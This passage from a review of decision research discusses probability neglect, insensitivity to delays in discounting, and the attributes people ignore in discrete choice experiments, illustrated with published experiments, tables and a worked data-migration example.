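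In both experiments, people with 7,000 points chose much like people with 3,000. They seem to have ignored the size of the loss as well as the size of the probability, perhaps because the researchers described the loss as losing everything. But the stakes were low. People started with points worth at most 70 cents, and the largest bonus was $2.58. Someone who could lose her savings might consider the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 15 in 10,000 more carefully. Perfors and Van Dam speculate that parents who see vaccination as the only risky choice may avoid it, and that pointing out the risk of not vaccinating might help.

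### Frightening outcomes

Sunstein argues that people neglect probability most when an outcome arouses strong emotion. His clearest evidence is an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. Other people imagined some chance of a $20 penalty instead. The median payments were:

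| Chance of the bad outcome | $20 penalty | Electric shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1 | $7 |
| 99% | $18 | $10 |

People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a nearly certain penalty as to avoid an unlikely one, but only 1.4 times as much to avoid a nearly certain shock as to avoid an unlikely one. If avoiding a nearly certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents. People offered about 70 times too much, even though they knew the probability.

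However, the two outcomes differ in more than emotion. A $20 penalty is already in dollars, so anyone can work out that 1 percent of it is 20 cents. A shock has no price, so people who have to invent one may name a modest sum whatever the probability. To test whether emotion is responsible, researchers would have to keep the outcome the same and vary how vividly they describe it.

Sunstein did this by asking 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a risk of cancer from arsenic in drinking water. For half of them, the question described the cancer as "very gruesome and intensely painful", eating away at the internal organs. The students picked from a list of amounts that ran from $0 to $800 or more. The table shows their average answers.

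| Risk eliminated | Plain description | Vivid description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $71 | $133 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $194 | $241 |

When the risk was ten times as large, students offered 2.7 times as much if the description was plain and 1.8 times as much if it was vivid. Sunstein predicted this pattern, but the difference between the two descriptions could easily be due to chance. There is much stronger evidence that students were insensitive to probability with both descriptions. With the plain description, their answers imply that preventing one case of cancer is worth $71 million if the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, but only $19 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A regulator who relied on such answers would spend more than three times as much per case on the rarer risk.

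Experiments by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein also describes, give stronger evidence that feelings matter. They compared radiation from nuclear waste, which tends to cause outrage, with radon, which does not. People felt much more threatened by the waste even when the risk was identical. Outrage had practically as large an effect on perceived threat as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. When the researchers added comparisons with normal levels of risk, outrage still had nearly the effect of a 2,000-fold increase in risk. The kind of context that Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman recommend may therefore be less effective when people are angry or afraid.

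Some scholars would defend people's reaction to the waste, arguing that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" and reasonably care whether a risk is voluntary, controllable and fairly distributed, as well as how many people it is likely to kill. Sunstein sees some truth in this but thinks that neglect of probability explains much of the disagreement between ordinary people and experts. Concern about fairness could justify a stronger reaction to nuclear waste than to radon at the same level of risk. It is harder to see how it could justify reacting the same way to a risk of 1 in 100,000 as to one of 1 in 1,000,000, as people in the nuclear waste experiments did.

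### Too much and too little

If people's reactions do not depend on probability, they will overreact to some risks and underreact to others. Suppose a homeowner will pay $100 to remove any risk of a fire that would cost her $1 million. That is a fair price if the chance of a fire is 1 in 10,000, but the fair price is only $1 if the chance is 1 in 1,000,000, and $10,000 if it is 1 in 100. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* emphasizes the overreaction, describing people who value eliminating a dreadful risk almost equally when the probabilities differ by a factor of 20 or more, and who therefore give up too much to remove the less likely one.

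In the insurance experiments that Sunstein cites, people treated the risk of a loss as zero when its probability fell below some threshold, and would pay little or nothing for insurance. Above that threshold, they would pay far more than the expected loss. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, also found many people who would pay nothing for insurance and many others who would pay surprisingly large amounts. The amount depended much more on how worried people were than on how likely they thought the loss was. When the researchers described the probability only vaguely, people offered almost the same amount even if it was a thousand times higher.

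An average can hide this split. If half the people in a survey pay nothing and the rest pay $200, the average is $100, an amount nobody chose, and it may stay there when the risk changes. The averages for small risks could be flat partly because they combine people who dismiss the risk with people who dread it. The two groups would need different help. Those who dread the risk need some idea of how unlikely it is, while those who dismiss it may not be thinking about the harm at all.

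### Probabilities that people use

In many experiments, people pay close attention to probability. When two gambles have similar expected values, most people prefer a good chance of a modest prize to a small chance of a large one, although they often put a higher price on the second gamble. Scale compatibility can explain the prices, since prizes and prices are both in dollars, but not why probability has so much influence on choices. Slovic and two colleagues therefore proposed that probability is the prominent attribute of a gamble.

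Selart and colleagues tested this outside gambling. They asked 32 students in Gothenburg to imagine choosing a medical treatment. For half the students, treatments differed in how effective they were and in the probability that they would work that well. For the other half, pain relief replaced effectiveness. One pair consisted of a treatment with a 60 percent chance of scoring 30 and one with a 30 percent chance of scoring 60. The students first filled in a missing value to make the two treatments in each pair equally attractive, then chose between the treatments and rated them.

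Students chose the treatment with the higher probability 68 percent of the time when the other attribute was effectiveness and 61 percent of the time when it was pain relief. It was also rated higher about as often (62 and 63 percent). This looks like a prominence effect for probability, but in matching, students gave probability slightly less weight than effectiveness, so it is odd to call probability the more important attribute in that group. The matching average also depended heavily on which value was missing. As in Slovic's first experiments, students may have used probability only to break ties.

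Another experiment in the same article gives the idea some indirect support. Students rated treatments that differed in effectiveness and pain relief, and half of them were told that every treatment worked in only 25 percent of cases. Effectiveness had 4.25 times as much influence as pain relief on the ratings of students who were not told the probability, and 2.32 times as much on the ratings of those who were. Selart and colleagues had expected this drop, on the theory that a prominent attribute takes influence away from the others. But the probability was the same for every treatment, so it could not help students tell them apart, and the result may mean only that a 25 percent chance of a cure made effectiveness seem less important.

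The probabilities in the main experiment ran from 5 to 90 percent. People have reference points for these that they lack for a risk of 1 in 100,000, because 0 and 100 percent are familiar and 90 percent is clearly close to the top. The same is true of proportions that are not probabilities. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe an experiment by Slovic and others in which people judged new airport safety equipment. Some read that it would save 150 lives, and others read that it would save a given percentage of 150 lives, between 85 and 98 percent. People who saw only one version rated saving more than 90 percent of 150 lives higher than saving all 150. Most people don't know whether 150 is a lot of lives for such equipment to save, but they know that 98 percent is excellent. Researchers call this effect proportion dominance.

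Proportion dominance can make people very sensitive to a probability stated as a percentage, even when the percentage is the less important number. But a person who judges by percentages will see little difference between 0.001 and 0.0001 percent, because both look like almost nothing.

### Size, format and task

The probabilities that people neglect are mainly small. There is good evidence that people often fail to distinguish between risks of 1 in 1,000 or less, but they notice the difference between a tiny risk and none. They rarely ignore the difference between 30 and 60 percent. The main exception is the electric shock, where a 1 percent chance and a 99 percent chance had nearly the same effect.

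How large a probability seems depends partly on how it is expressed. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues report that managers are far more likely to take an earthquake risk seriously if they hear that the chance is 1 in 5 over the 25-year life of a plant than if they hear that it is 1 in 100 each year. The two figures are about equivalent, since a 1 in 100 chance each year gives a 22 percent chance over 25 years. Sunstein cites a study in which 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt when they read that the chance of dying was 0.00000025 per trip. People are more willing to wear one if they hear that they have a one in three chance of a serious accident over 50 years of driving. Over a longer period, the probability is large enough for people to judge.

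Perfors and Van Dam summarize a large body of research in which people gave rare events too much weight when they read their probabilities and too little when they learned about them from experience. About 1 in 10,000 motorcyclists dies in an accident, so most riders will never know anyone who did, and their own experience suggests that the risk is zero. The few who do know someone will probably greatly overestimate it.

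The task also matters. *Risky Decisions*, a review of the research on risk defusing, confirms that people are less interested in probabilities in realistic scenarios than in gambles. A gambler can't change the odds and has to rely mostly on them, while a manager or a patient can look for a way to avoid the harm. Experiments with gambles are therefore likely to overstate how much people use probabilities in everyday decisions. Experiments in which people have to ask for every fact may understate how much they would use a probability given to them in a form they could judge.

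Treating a very small risk as zero is often sensible for one person. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 500,000 risk, which few people would benefit from worrying about. But if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 will be harmed, and an official who dismisses it for the same reason an individual would is making a much larger mistake.

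## Do people ignore delays?

Most people would rather have $1,000 today than in ten years. Economists call giving an outcome less weight because it comes later "discounting". A person who discounts heavily may care very little about the distant future, but she is still taking the length of the wait into account. Someone who ignores delays responds to one year and ten years in much the same way.

### Impatience and sensitivity to time

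Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *The Fragility of Time*, separate the two with a formula for the share of its present value that an outcome keeps after a delay of t:

share = exp(−(a × t)^b).

Here a is impatience and b is time sensitivity. When b is 1, an outcome loses the same percentage of its value with each year of delay, as standard economic theory recommends. As b approaches 0, the person comes closer to dividing time into now and later and giving everything later the same reduced weight.

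Suppose Anna and Ben are equally impatient (a is 0.2 per year), but b is 1 for Anna and 0.1 for Ben. The table shows what a promise of $1,000 is worth to each of them today.

| Delay | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $819 | $427 |
| 5 years | $368 | $368 |
| 10 years | $135 | $342 |
| 30 years | $2 | $302 |

Anna discounts an outcome by 18 percent for each year of delay. Ben discounts it by more than half for the first year and very little after that. He gives an outcome 30 years away more than a hundred times as much weight as Anna does, although he would seem shortsighted to anyone who saw only his answer for one year.

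Ben is an extreme case of hyperbolic discounting, in which the yearly discount rate falls as the delay gets longer. Kim and Zauberman (2009), in *Perception of Anticipatory Time in Temporal Discounting*, cite a typical result from the economist Richard Thaler. People who imagined winning $15 in a lottery wanted $30 if they had to wait three months and $60 if they had to wait a year. If they had doubled the amount every three months, they would have wanted $240 after a year.

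### A delay with nothing to compare it with

A year is easier to understand than a harmonic distortion of 0.01 percent, but people may still have no idea how much a year's wait should reduce the value of a prize. General Evaluability Theory implies that they will respond weakly to the length of the wait unless they can compare it with another. *Magnitude, Time, and Risk Differ Similarly between Joint and Single Evaluations* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) reports nine studies which found that people are more sensitive to changes in delay near zero than to changes in longer delays, and that this difference is greater when they judge one option alone. People treated tiny risks similarly, noticing whether a risk was present but not how large it was.

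Ebert and Prelec review older research on "duration neglect" by Kahneman and others, who found that people give an event's duration little or no weight when they evaluate the event as a whole, whether they are looking back on it or imagining it in advance. Part of the reason seems to be inattention, since people give longer estimates of a duration if they know beforehand to pay attention to it. They are also more sensitive to duration when they choose between events than when they rate them.

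Ebert and Prelec reason that people should neglect delays too, because a delay is itself a duration. This is plausible, but waiting a year for a check is not much like sitting through a long medical procedure, so delays need to be tested separately.

In the first experiment, 309 people imagined winning $80 that they would receive after a day, a week, a month, three months or a year. In this matching task, they filled in the amount they would find equally attractive if they received it today. Time sensitivity (b) was 0.35 when each person considered only one delay and 0.57 when each considered all five. Under constant discounting, the exponent in the formula becomes ten times as large when the delay becomes ten times as long. With these values of b, it becomes only 2.2 and 3.7 times as large, respectively.

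People who saw all five delays also learned their range, which made a large difference when students judged the sound quality of a CD changer. Ebert and Prelec therefore told some people who considered only one delay that winners might have to wait for any of the five periods. This had little effect at any delay, and the average valuation was $69.93 with the information and $69.24 without it. So a lack of reference information is probably not the main problem. It seems more likely that people don't think much about the length of a delay until they have to deal with several.

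### How easily sensitivity changes

Three further experiments support the idea that attention is what matters. In each, students rated 15 gift certificates that differed on three attributes, including the date they would arrive or become valid.

| What differed between groups | Less sensitive group | b | More sensitive group | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of delays considered | One | 0.35 | Five | 0.57 |
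| Time to answer | One minute | 0.27 | Unlimited | 0.60 |
| Instructions | No special instruction | 0.23 | Treat arrival time consistently | 0.43 |
| How the delay appeared | In words | 0.44 | One slash mark for every two weeks | 0.57 |

The experiment with a time limit used restaurant certificates. Students who had as long as they wanted gave the date more influence than the restaurant or the size of the meal. The date mattered less to students who had only a minute, although it should have mattered even more if people in a hurry simply kept the most important attribute. The restaurant seemed to matter more to these students, but the evidence for this is weak once the analysis includes students who seemed to prefer later dates.

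Ebert and Prelec also told students to treat the certificates' dollar values consistently, or showed those values as rows of slash marks, but neither cue gave the values more influence. In one experiment this might have been because money already had the most influence and had little room to gain more. But in the experiment with slash marks, the date had the most influence, and still only the cue for time made a difference.

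When people became more sensitive to time, they gave near outcomes more weight and distant outcomes less. For the $80 prize, even three months counted as distant. Getting people to think harder about a delay can therefore make them care less about what happens at the end of it.

### How long the future feels

Another possible reason for hyperbolic discounting is that long periods do not feel as long as they are. Zauberman, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Discounting Time and Time Discounting*, found that people's sense of a future duration grows more slowly than the duration itself. Their participants' discount rates fell over calendar time, as usual, but were fairly constant when the researchers calculated them over perceived time.

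In a similar experiment, Kim and Zauberman asked 66 students to show how long periods of 3 to 36 months felt by stretching a bar on a screen. The bar could extend beyond the edge of the screen, so the screen's width did not limit the answers for longer periods. Perceived time grew roughly as real time to the power of 0.72, so 36 months felt about 6 times as long as 3 months, although it is 12 times as long.

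The students also said how much they would want for waiting to receive a $75 gift certificate. Calculated over calendar time, their average discount rate fell from 119 percent a year for a 3-month wait to 41 percent for a 36-month wait. Calculated over perceived time, it fell from 75 to 53 percent, so perceived time explains much of the decline but not all of it.

Zauberman and colleagues also found that discounting became less hyperbolic after they prompted people to think about duration. This fits with the effects of Ebert and Prelec's instructions and slash marks, and suggests that people's sense of future time can change.

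### The same pattern without any waiting

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, propose that hyperbolic discounting comes largely from the difficulty of valuing delayed payments. To value $50 in 12 months, people have to combine an amount with a delay, and those who find this hard may give answers that change too little as the delay changes. To test this, they devised problems that were just as difficult but involved no delay. People valued $50 that would be reduced by 4 percent 12 times and then paid immediately. The correct answer is 50 × 0.96¹², or about $31, so any other answer is a mistake.

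All 500 participants did both tasks, in random order. The researchers compared only the task each person did first, so that one task could not influence the other. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. In the task with real delays, the implied yearly discount rate fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. In the task with shrinking payments, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra steps. Misperceived time cannot explain the second figure, because nobody had to wait.

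The two tasks may produce similar results for different reasons. People may be bad at multiplying by 0.96 repeatedly but never attempt such a calculation when they think about next year's money. Enke and colleagues reply that the same individuals tended to give similar answers in both tasks. The correlation was 0.34, about as high as other researchers have found when people answer identical questions about delayed money several months apart. Some of that correlation could come from the format, since both tasks used the same kind of list and a person who tends to settle near the middle of a list would look insensitive in both. But Ebert and Prelec's participants wrote in their own figures for the $80 prize and were also insensitive, so the format cannot be the whole explanation.

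Enke and colleagues also asked 645 other people how certain they were that their answers reflected what delayed payments were worth to them, and repeated some questions to see whether the answers changed. As the delay grew from about 1 month to 84 months, the implied yearly rate fell by a factor of 4.5 when people had any doubt about their answer, and by a factor of 2 when they had none. In decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, the rate fell only a tenth as steeply as in the rest. The researchers conclude that errors account for at least 90 percent of the decline. That figure seems too precise, because the comparison relies on people's own reports of certainty, and people who are sure of their answers may differ in other ways, such as having more experience with interest rates.

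A further experiment is better evidence of cause and effect because the researchers deliberately made the problem harder. They showed 302 people amounts or dates as arithmetic expressions and gave them 25 seconds to answer. The expression for one year, for example, included "(6*2/3-3) years". People reported more doubt, contradicted themselves more often and discounted more hyperbolically. The time limit may have caused some of this, as one did in Ebert and Prelec's experiment.

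Difficulty does not explain everything. When Enke and colleagues moved both the earlier and the later payment four or six months into the future, people became slightly more patient, by about 4 percentage points a year. The equivalent change to shrinking payments had the opposite effect. So people do seem to find immediate money especially attractive, but much less so than the overall shape of their discounting would suggest. Misperceived time may also play a part, because the students who stretched a bar to show how long 36 months felt did not have to calculate any amounts of money.

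If much of the pattern is error, advice should help. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient.

### Harms that come late

Suppose Anna and Ben must each decide whether to approve a cheap waste pond that will eventually leak and cost $10 million to clean up, and that they discount this cost as they discounted the $1,000. If the leak comes in 30 years, the cost counts as about $25,000 to Anna and $3 million to Ben. Ben considers the harm but neglects its timing. He would pay only about $400,000 today to postpone the leak from year 10 to year 30, whereas Anna would pay $1.3 million.

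People are more likely to ignore a late harm completely if they consider only a limited period. Ebert and Prelec call this an "extended present", in which everything before some date has full weight and everything after it has none. They think a division between now and later fits most people's answers better, but a manager who has to meet this year's budget might well use an extended present. An early benefit can also outweigh a late harm because it is prominent, much as the earlier payment was the primary attribute in Tversky and colleagues' 1988 benefit-plan problem. The manager may then understand exactly when the pond will leak and approve it anyway because it saves money now.

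So putting the date of a harm in bold type could backfire. If people become more sensitive to time, they will probably take a leak next month more seriously and a leak in 30 years less seriously. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the distant future should count. Ebert and Prelec suggest that insensitivity to time may protect people's long-term goals, because constant discounting reduces distant outcomes to almost nothing, as it did with Anna's $2.

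These predictions rest on experiments with money, meals and gift certificates, which are all things people want. According to *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, people discount gains more than losses, so a late harm may keep more of its weight than a late reward of the same size. Mansell and colleagues, in *Assessing patience and predictivity validity for mixed sign intertemporal choices*, point out that most research has used choices between gains alone, while many real decisions, such as smoking, combine an early gain with a later loss. The effects may go in the same direction in such decisions, but there is little reason to expect the same values of b.

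How long a harm lasts is separate from when it begins. If Ben reacts to 50 years of contaminated water much as he would to 5, he underestimates the harm itself, because each additional year means more people drinking the water.

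## Which attributes drop out when options have many?

Most experiments on prominence and evaluability describe each option by two attributes, such as cost and deaths. A vaccine, a job or a building project has many more. The best evidence on how people handle many attributes comes from discrete choice experiments, which are surveys in which people repeatedly choose between options whose attributes vary from one choice to the next. Economists use the answers to estimate how much each attribute matters to people, often in money. The usual analysis assumes that everyone considers every attribute, so the estimates can be wrong when people ignore some of them, which is called attribute non-attendance.

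Adding attributes makes people skip some of them. Spinks and Mortimer had 32 university staff and research students choose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither. The options had three to eight attributes, and an eye tracker recorded which ones each person looked at. The number of attributes predicted skipping better than time pressure, question order or the participants' characteristics. Most people skipped different attributes from one choice to the next, as they would if they were using elimination by aspects.

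*How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?* tested simpler choices instead. Its 1,432 Australian respondents chose between pairs of health states with five attributes, such as mobility and pain. When all five differed between the two states, an estimated 22 to 28 percent of people considered all of them, depending on how the pairs were constructed. When two of the five were the same in both states, 28 to 54 percent did. But the estimated share who considered none of the attributes and chose at random also rose in three of the four comparisons, in one case from 9 to 23 percent. The easier choices may have made some people more careful and others less so.

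### Asking people and inferring from their choices

Researchers can ask people afterward which attributes they ignored, or infer this from their choices. To infer it, they usually divide people into groups that each give zero weight to a different set of attributes, then estimate the size of each group. With five attributes there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets, including the empty set for people who ignore nothing.

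In *Inferred vs stated attribute non-attendance in choice experiments*, Hole, Kolstad and Gyrd-Hansen (2013) used both methods with 571 Norwegian doctors. Each doctor made 12 choices between two medicines for an imaginary patient. In the simple model, all the doctors who considered an attribute gave it the same weight. In the flexible model, which fitted the choices better, the weight could vary between doctors. The table shows the share who ignored each attribute.

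| Attribute | Doctors' own reports | Simple model | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 23% | 37% | 8% |
| Effectiveness | 9% | 22% | 8% |
| Cost to the patient | 25% | Under 1% | 0% |
| Patient's preference | 16% | 25% | 20% |
| Doctor's experience with the medicine | 26% | 27% | 3% |

The simple model gives higher figures than the flexible one mostly because it counts a low weight as no weight, the error that Hess and colleagues warned about. The doctors' reports differ from both models for other reasons. A quarter of the doctors said they had ignored the cost to the patient, but almost all of them chose as if it mattered. Hole and colleagues suggest that the doctors wanted to show that this cost was not their main concern. Some may also have said they ignored it because it rarely changed their choice.

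The reports are still informative. In a version of the flexible model that used them, a doctor who said he had ignored total cost had a 50 percent chance of having ignored it, compared with 3 percent for a doctor who said he had considered it. But reports also vary with how researchers conduct a survey. In *Mode and Frame Matter*, among people who said they had ignored at least one attribute, about 11 percent of an internet panel said they had ignored cost, compared with 24 percent of another group.

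The choice of model can matter even more than it did for the doctors. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, asked 202 community health workers to choose between pairs of jobs with six attributes, or to stay in their current job. The simple model implied that 100 percent of them ignored salary, and the flexible model implied that none did. Even the second result doesn't mean that they all understood the salaries on offer. The workers seemed to prefer a salary 20 percent below average to an average one, and Arora and colleagues suspect that some read "20%" as 20 percent more. The flexible model counts workers who made this mistake as having considered salary, because they gave it some weight.

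Flexible models can also indicate non-attendance where there may be none. *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models* (2018) reports that about 23 percent of people ignored waiting time. However, its model did not allow anyone to prefer a longer wait, so it would have given waiting time a weight of zero for people whose choices suggested that preference.

### How often people ignore cost and risk

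*Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research* (Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead, 2026) describes a review of 32 articles. On average, 47 percent of people considered every attribute, 30 percent ignored cost and 42 percent ignored at least one other attribute. The share who ignored cost ranged from 0 to 78 percent, so the average is a poor guide to any particular survey. In a separate review of environmental studies, between 60 and 90 percent ignored cost.

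People may ignore cost so often in these surveys because they don't actually have to pay. Some also ignore it because they refuse to trade nature for money. Someone who ignores cost looks as if she would pay any price. When Hindsley and colleagues reanalysed a survey about restoring a Florida estuary and allowed for a group that ignored every attribute, their estimates of what people would pay fell by 15 to 20 percent.

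People also ignore how much of a good they would get. In a study of Great Lakes fisheries that Hindsley and colleagues describe, an estimated 31 percent of people ignored only the size of the improvement, 14 percent ignored only the cost and 11 percent ignored both. Evaluability would predict this, since few people know how large an improvement in a fishery ought to be.

Health studies often include a risk as one of the attributes. In *Attribute nonattendance in COVID‐19 vaccine choice*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) had 1,576 Chinese adults make four choices, each between two vaccines and no vaccine. The vaccines differed in effectiveness, length of protection, adverse reactions and price. Xiao and colleagues report the share of respondents who ignored each attribute and the size of each group of respondents. The reported shares don't always match the totals from adding up the groups,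 so the table shows both. The flexible model, which allowed groups to give the attributes different weights, fitted better.

| Attribute ignored | Simple model, reported | Simple model, sum of groups | Flexible model, reported | Flexible model, sum of groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 73% | 73% | 64% | 44% |
| Effectiveness | 30% | 30% | 21% | 32% |
| Length of protection | 43% | 49% | 7% | 2% |
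| Adverse reactions | 27% | 47% | 7% | 2% |

Each person made only four choices, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But people ignored price most often by every measure, and in the better model almost no one ignored adverse reactions. The reactions were either "mild" or absent, a difference anyone can judge without knowing about other vaccines.

Results are mixed on whether people ignore numerical risks. *Understanding the Impact of Different Modes of Information Provision on Preferences* surveyed 1,000 people about screening newborn babies. Fifteen percent always chose the program with the lower rate of false positives, meaning healthy babies who test positive, so a probability was apparently the only attribute that mattered to them. *Preferences of patients and physicians in the United States for relapsed/refractory follicular lymphoma treatments* found that the only attribute without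 a reliable effect on patients' choices was cytokine release syndrome, an immune reaction that some cancer treatments cause. Every attribute affected the physicians' choices. Perhaps patients didn't know how bad the syndrome is, as physicians would, but they may also have understood it and thought treatment was worth the risk.

*Evaluating Patient Preferences for Clinical Trial Endpoints in Early-Stage Cancer* reports how three attributes given as percentages affected treatment choices. The odds that someone would choose a new treatment were 3.5 times as high when five-year survival with the standard treatment was 25 percent lower. They were 1.55 times as high when the new treatment was 25 percent better at preventing the disease from advancing, but only 1.11 times as high when its risk of long-term side effects was 25 percent lower. Since all three were percentages, difficulty with percentages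 cannot explain why long-term side effects counted least. Short-term side effects, which were described in words, had a large influence. The odds were 6.7 times as high for a treatment with no or mild short-term side effects as for one with severe ones.

Some patients may decide based on survival alone. In *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects in the treatment of metastatic breast cancer*, 34 of 105 women always chose the treatment with the longest survival. The researchers could not tell whether these women were taking a shortcut or would accept any of the side effects to live longer. Interviews can help answer such questions. In *Exploring how individuals complete the choice tasks in a discrete choice experiment*, about a third of people based their decision on fewer than three attributes. Most understood the numbers used for risks, but many could not repeat which outcomes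 those risks referred to.

These studies suggest that people are more likely to ignore cost first than risk, at least when the payment is hypothetical. They do not support the idea that risk is usually the first attribute people ignore.

### Paying attention but responding too little

An attribute can also lose influence while people are thinking about it. *Behavioral Attenuation* (Enke, Graeber and colleagues, 2025) reports 31 experiments in which 8,200 people made decisions such as how hard to work at a given wage or how much to save at a given interest rate. After each decision, people stated how likely it was that a different one would have been better for them. In 93 percent of the experiments, people with more doubt responded less to changes in the wage, the interest rate or whatever else the researchers varied. On average, people responded a third less when they saw a 50 percent chance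 of having decided wrongly than when they had no doubt. In the eight experiments where the researchers knew the correct answers, people responded less than they should have.

Paying people ten times as much made no meaningful difference, so laziness is probably not the main cause. The experiments usually varied only one number, and people knew to attend to it, so the results don't show which attributes people ignore when there are many. But they suggest that when an attribute gets a low weight in a discrete choice experiment, people may care about it but be unsure how to use it.

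Enke and colleagues also had people compare their decisions across several values of the same number, and found mixed evidence that this helped. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on side-by-side displays. People had less doubt, and responded more, near points where the problem becomes simple, such as a wage of zero.

### Combining prominence and evaluability

An attribute can be prominent, easy to evaluate, both or neither. The table shows the influence expected in each case, extrapolated from experiments that mostly studied prominence and evaluability separately.

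| | Easy to judge alone | Hard to judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent | Strong in most tasks, and strongest when people must choose. Example: whether a treatment can kill | Weak when people see one option, strong when they choose between two. Example: how many lives a charity saves |
| Less prominent | Strong when people rate one option, weaker when they choose between two. Example: a torn cover on a dictionary | Weak in most tasks, and the most likely to drop out. Example: sound distortion, for a shopper who mainly wants a CD changer that holds many discs |

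The two effects can conflict in the last case. A side-by-side display helps the shopper see which CD changer sounds better. But people usually look at products side by side to choose one, and choosing favors the prominent attribute, as Fischer and Hawkins found. She may notice the better sound and still buy the other model because it holds 20 discs. Hsee's students gave sound more influence when they saw both CD changers, but they were naming prices rather than choosing. So experiments that ask people to price options may overstate how much a side-by-side display would help a hard-to-judge attribute in a choice.

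### Two plans for moving data

In an example with invented numbers, an AI system proposes two plans for moving a company's customer records to new servers. Plan A takes 10 fewer hours of staff time than Plan B, a saving of $1,000. Losing the data would cost $10 million. The chance of losing it is 1 in 2,000 under Plan A and 1 in 40,000 under Plan B.

The expected loss is $10,000,000 ÷ 2,000 = $5,000 for Plan A and $10,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = $250 for Plan B. Plan B therefore reduces the expected loss by $4,750 but costs $1,000 more in staff time, so it is better by $3,750. But a manager who treats both risks as "very small" sees no difference between them and chooses Plan A to save the 10 hours.

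| Plan B's risk | How the manager treats the risks | What Plan B's lower risk is worth to her | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 40,000 | Calculates expected losses | $4,750 | B, by $3,750 |
| 1 in 40,000 | Reads both as "very small" | $0 | A, by $1,000 |
| Zero | Calculates expected losses | $5,000 | B, by $4,000 |
| Zero | Reads them as "some risk" and "no risk" | Whatever she would pay for "no risk" | B, if that is more than $1,000 |

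Reducing Plan B's risk from 1 in 40,000 to zero is worth only $250, but it may reverse the manager's choice, because people notice the difference between a small risk and none. This can also lead her to choose the worse plan. If the risk were 1 in 40,000 under Plan A and zero under Plan B, Plan A would be better by $750, but a manager who will pay more than $1,000 for "no risk" would still choose Plan B.

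Making safety prominent would not necessarily help. A manager who puts safety first but sees two "very small" risks will conclude that the plans are equally safe and choose between them by the hours. If she notices that one risk is 20 times the other, her choice will depend on which attribute is prominent. She will choose Plan B if she puts safety first, but may well choose Plan A if she puts speed first, because she can't tell from the ratio alone whether the difference in risk is worth 10 hours.

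### What theories of attention predict

Economists have proposed several theories about which attributes keep their weight, and the two plans show how they differ.

In Botond Kőszegi and Adam Szeidl's focusing theory, people give more weight to an attribute when the options differ more on it, measured by how much the difference matters to them. Here the difference is worth $4,750 for risk and $1,000 for time, so the theory predicts that the manager will focus on risk and choose Plan B.

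The salience theory of Pedro Bordalo, Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer relies on relative differences. A simple measure of how much a value stands out divides its distance from the average of the options by the sum of the value and that average. If Plan A saves 30 hours and Plan B saves 20, the average is 25, so Plan A's time saving scores 5/55, or 0.09, and Plan B's scores 5/45, or 0.11. If the probability of losing the data counts as an attribute, it scores 0.31 for Plan A and 0.83 for Plan B. Risk stands out much more than time, which again favors Plan B.

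Xavier Gabaix's sparsity theory can explain why someone would choose Plan A. A person starts from a default, such as the assumption that all plans are about equally risky, and moves away from it only for attributes that usually matter enough to be worth thinking about. In a simple version, attention to an attribute is 1 − c/s, or zero if that is negative, where c is the cost of thinking about the attribute and s is the usual gain from doing so. Suppose c is $200. If the plans a manager sees usually differ so little in risk that s is $50, her attention to risk is zero and she chooses Plan A. If s is $1,000, her attention is 0.8, so she treats the $4,750 difference as $3,800 and chooses Plan B. Because attention depends on how much an attribute usually matters, a manager who is used to safe plans is likely to miss a dangerous one.

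In four experiments, Hair and Bond (2018, *Attribute Dismissal and Valence Effects in Preferential Decision Processing*) found that whether people think harder about bad values than good ones depends on how important the attribute is.

Focusing and salience theories predict Plan B only if the manager can tell the two risks apart. If both seem "very small" to her, she perceives no difference to which she could give extra weight. These theories therefore need to be combined with evaluability to predict how people respond to small probabilities.

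*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) supposes that a person notices each attribute with a certain probability. In one version of the model, the chance that she picks an option that is best on every attribute is the product of these probabilities. If each is 0.9, she picks it 81 percent of the time when there are two attributes but only 35 percent of the time when there are ten, and otherwise mostly picks nothing. This could explain why people put off complicated decisions, though deferring so often seems extreme when one option has no drawbacks. In another version, which averages the probabilities instead of multiplying them, people defer much less. Both versions use only the order of the options on each attribute, so they treat the difference between risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 2,001 the same as the difference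 between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 40,000. The probabilities of noticing also have to come from data on people's choices, so the model does not predict in advance which attribute will drop out.

None of these theories gives zero much of a special role. Eliminating Plan B's risk raises the difference in expected loss only from $4,750 to $5,000, and the salience of that risk from 0.83 to 1. Arad and Maltz (2021), in *Turning-on Dimensional Prominence in Decision Making*, propose that a value of zero on an undesirable attribute draws attention to that attribute, which then gets more weight in judging all the options. They asked people to rank three ways of dividing real money between themselves and someone else. Two of the divisions were always 100–140 and 100–160, with the smaller amount going to the person ranking them. The third was 100–100 for some people and 100–130 for others. People who saw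 the equal division, which has no inequality, were more inclined to prefer 100–140 to 100–160.

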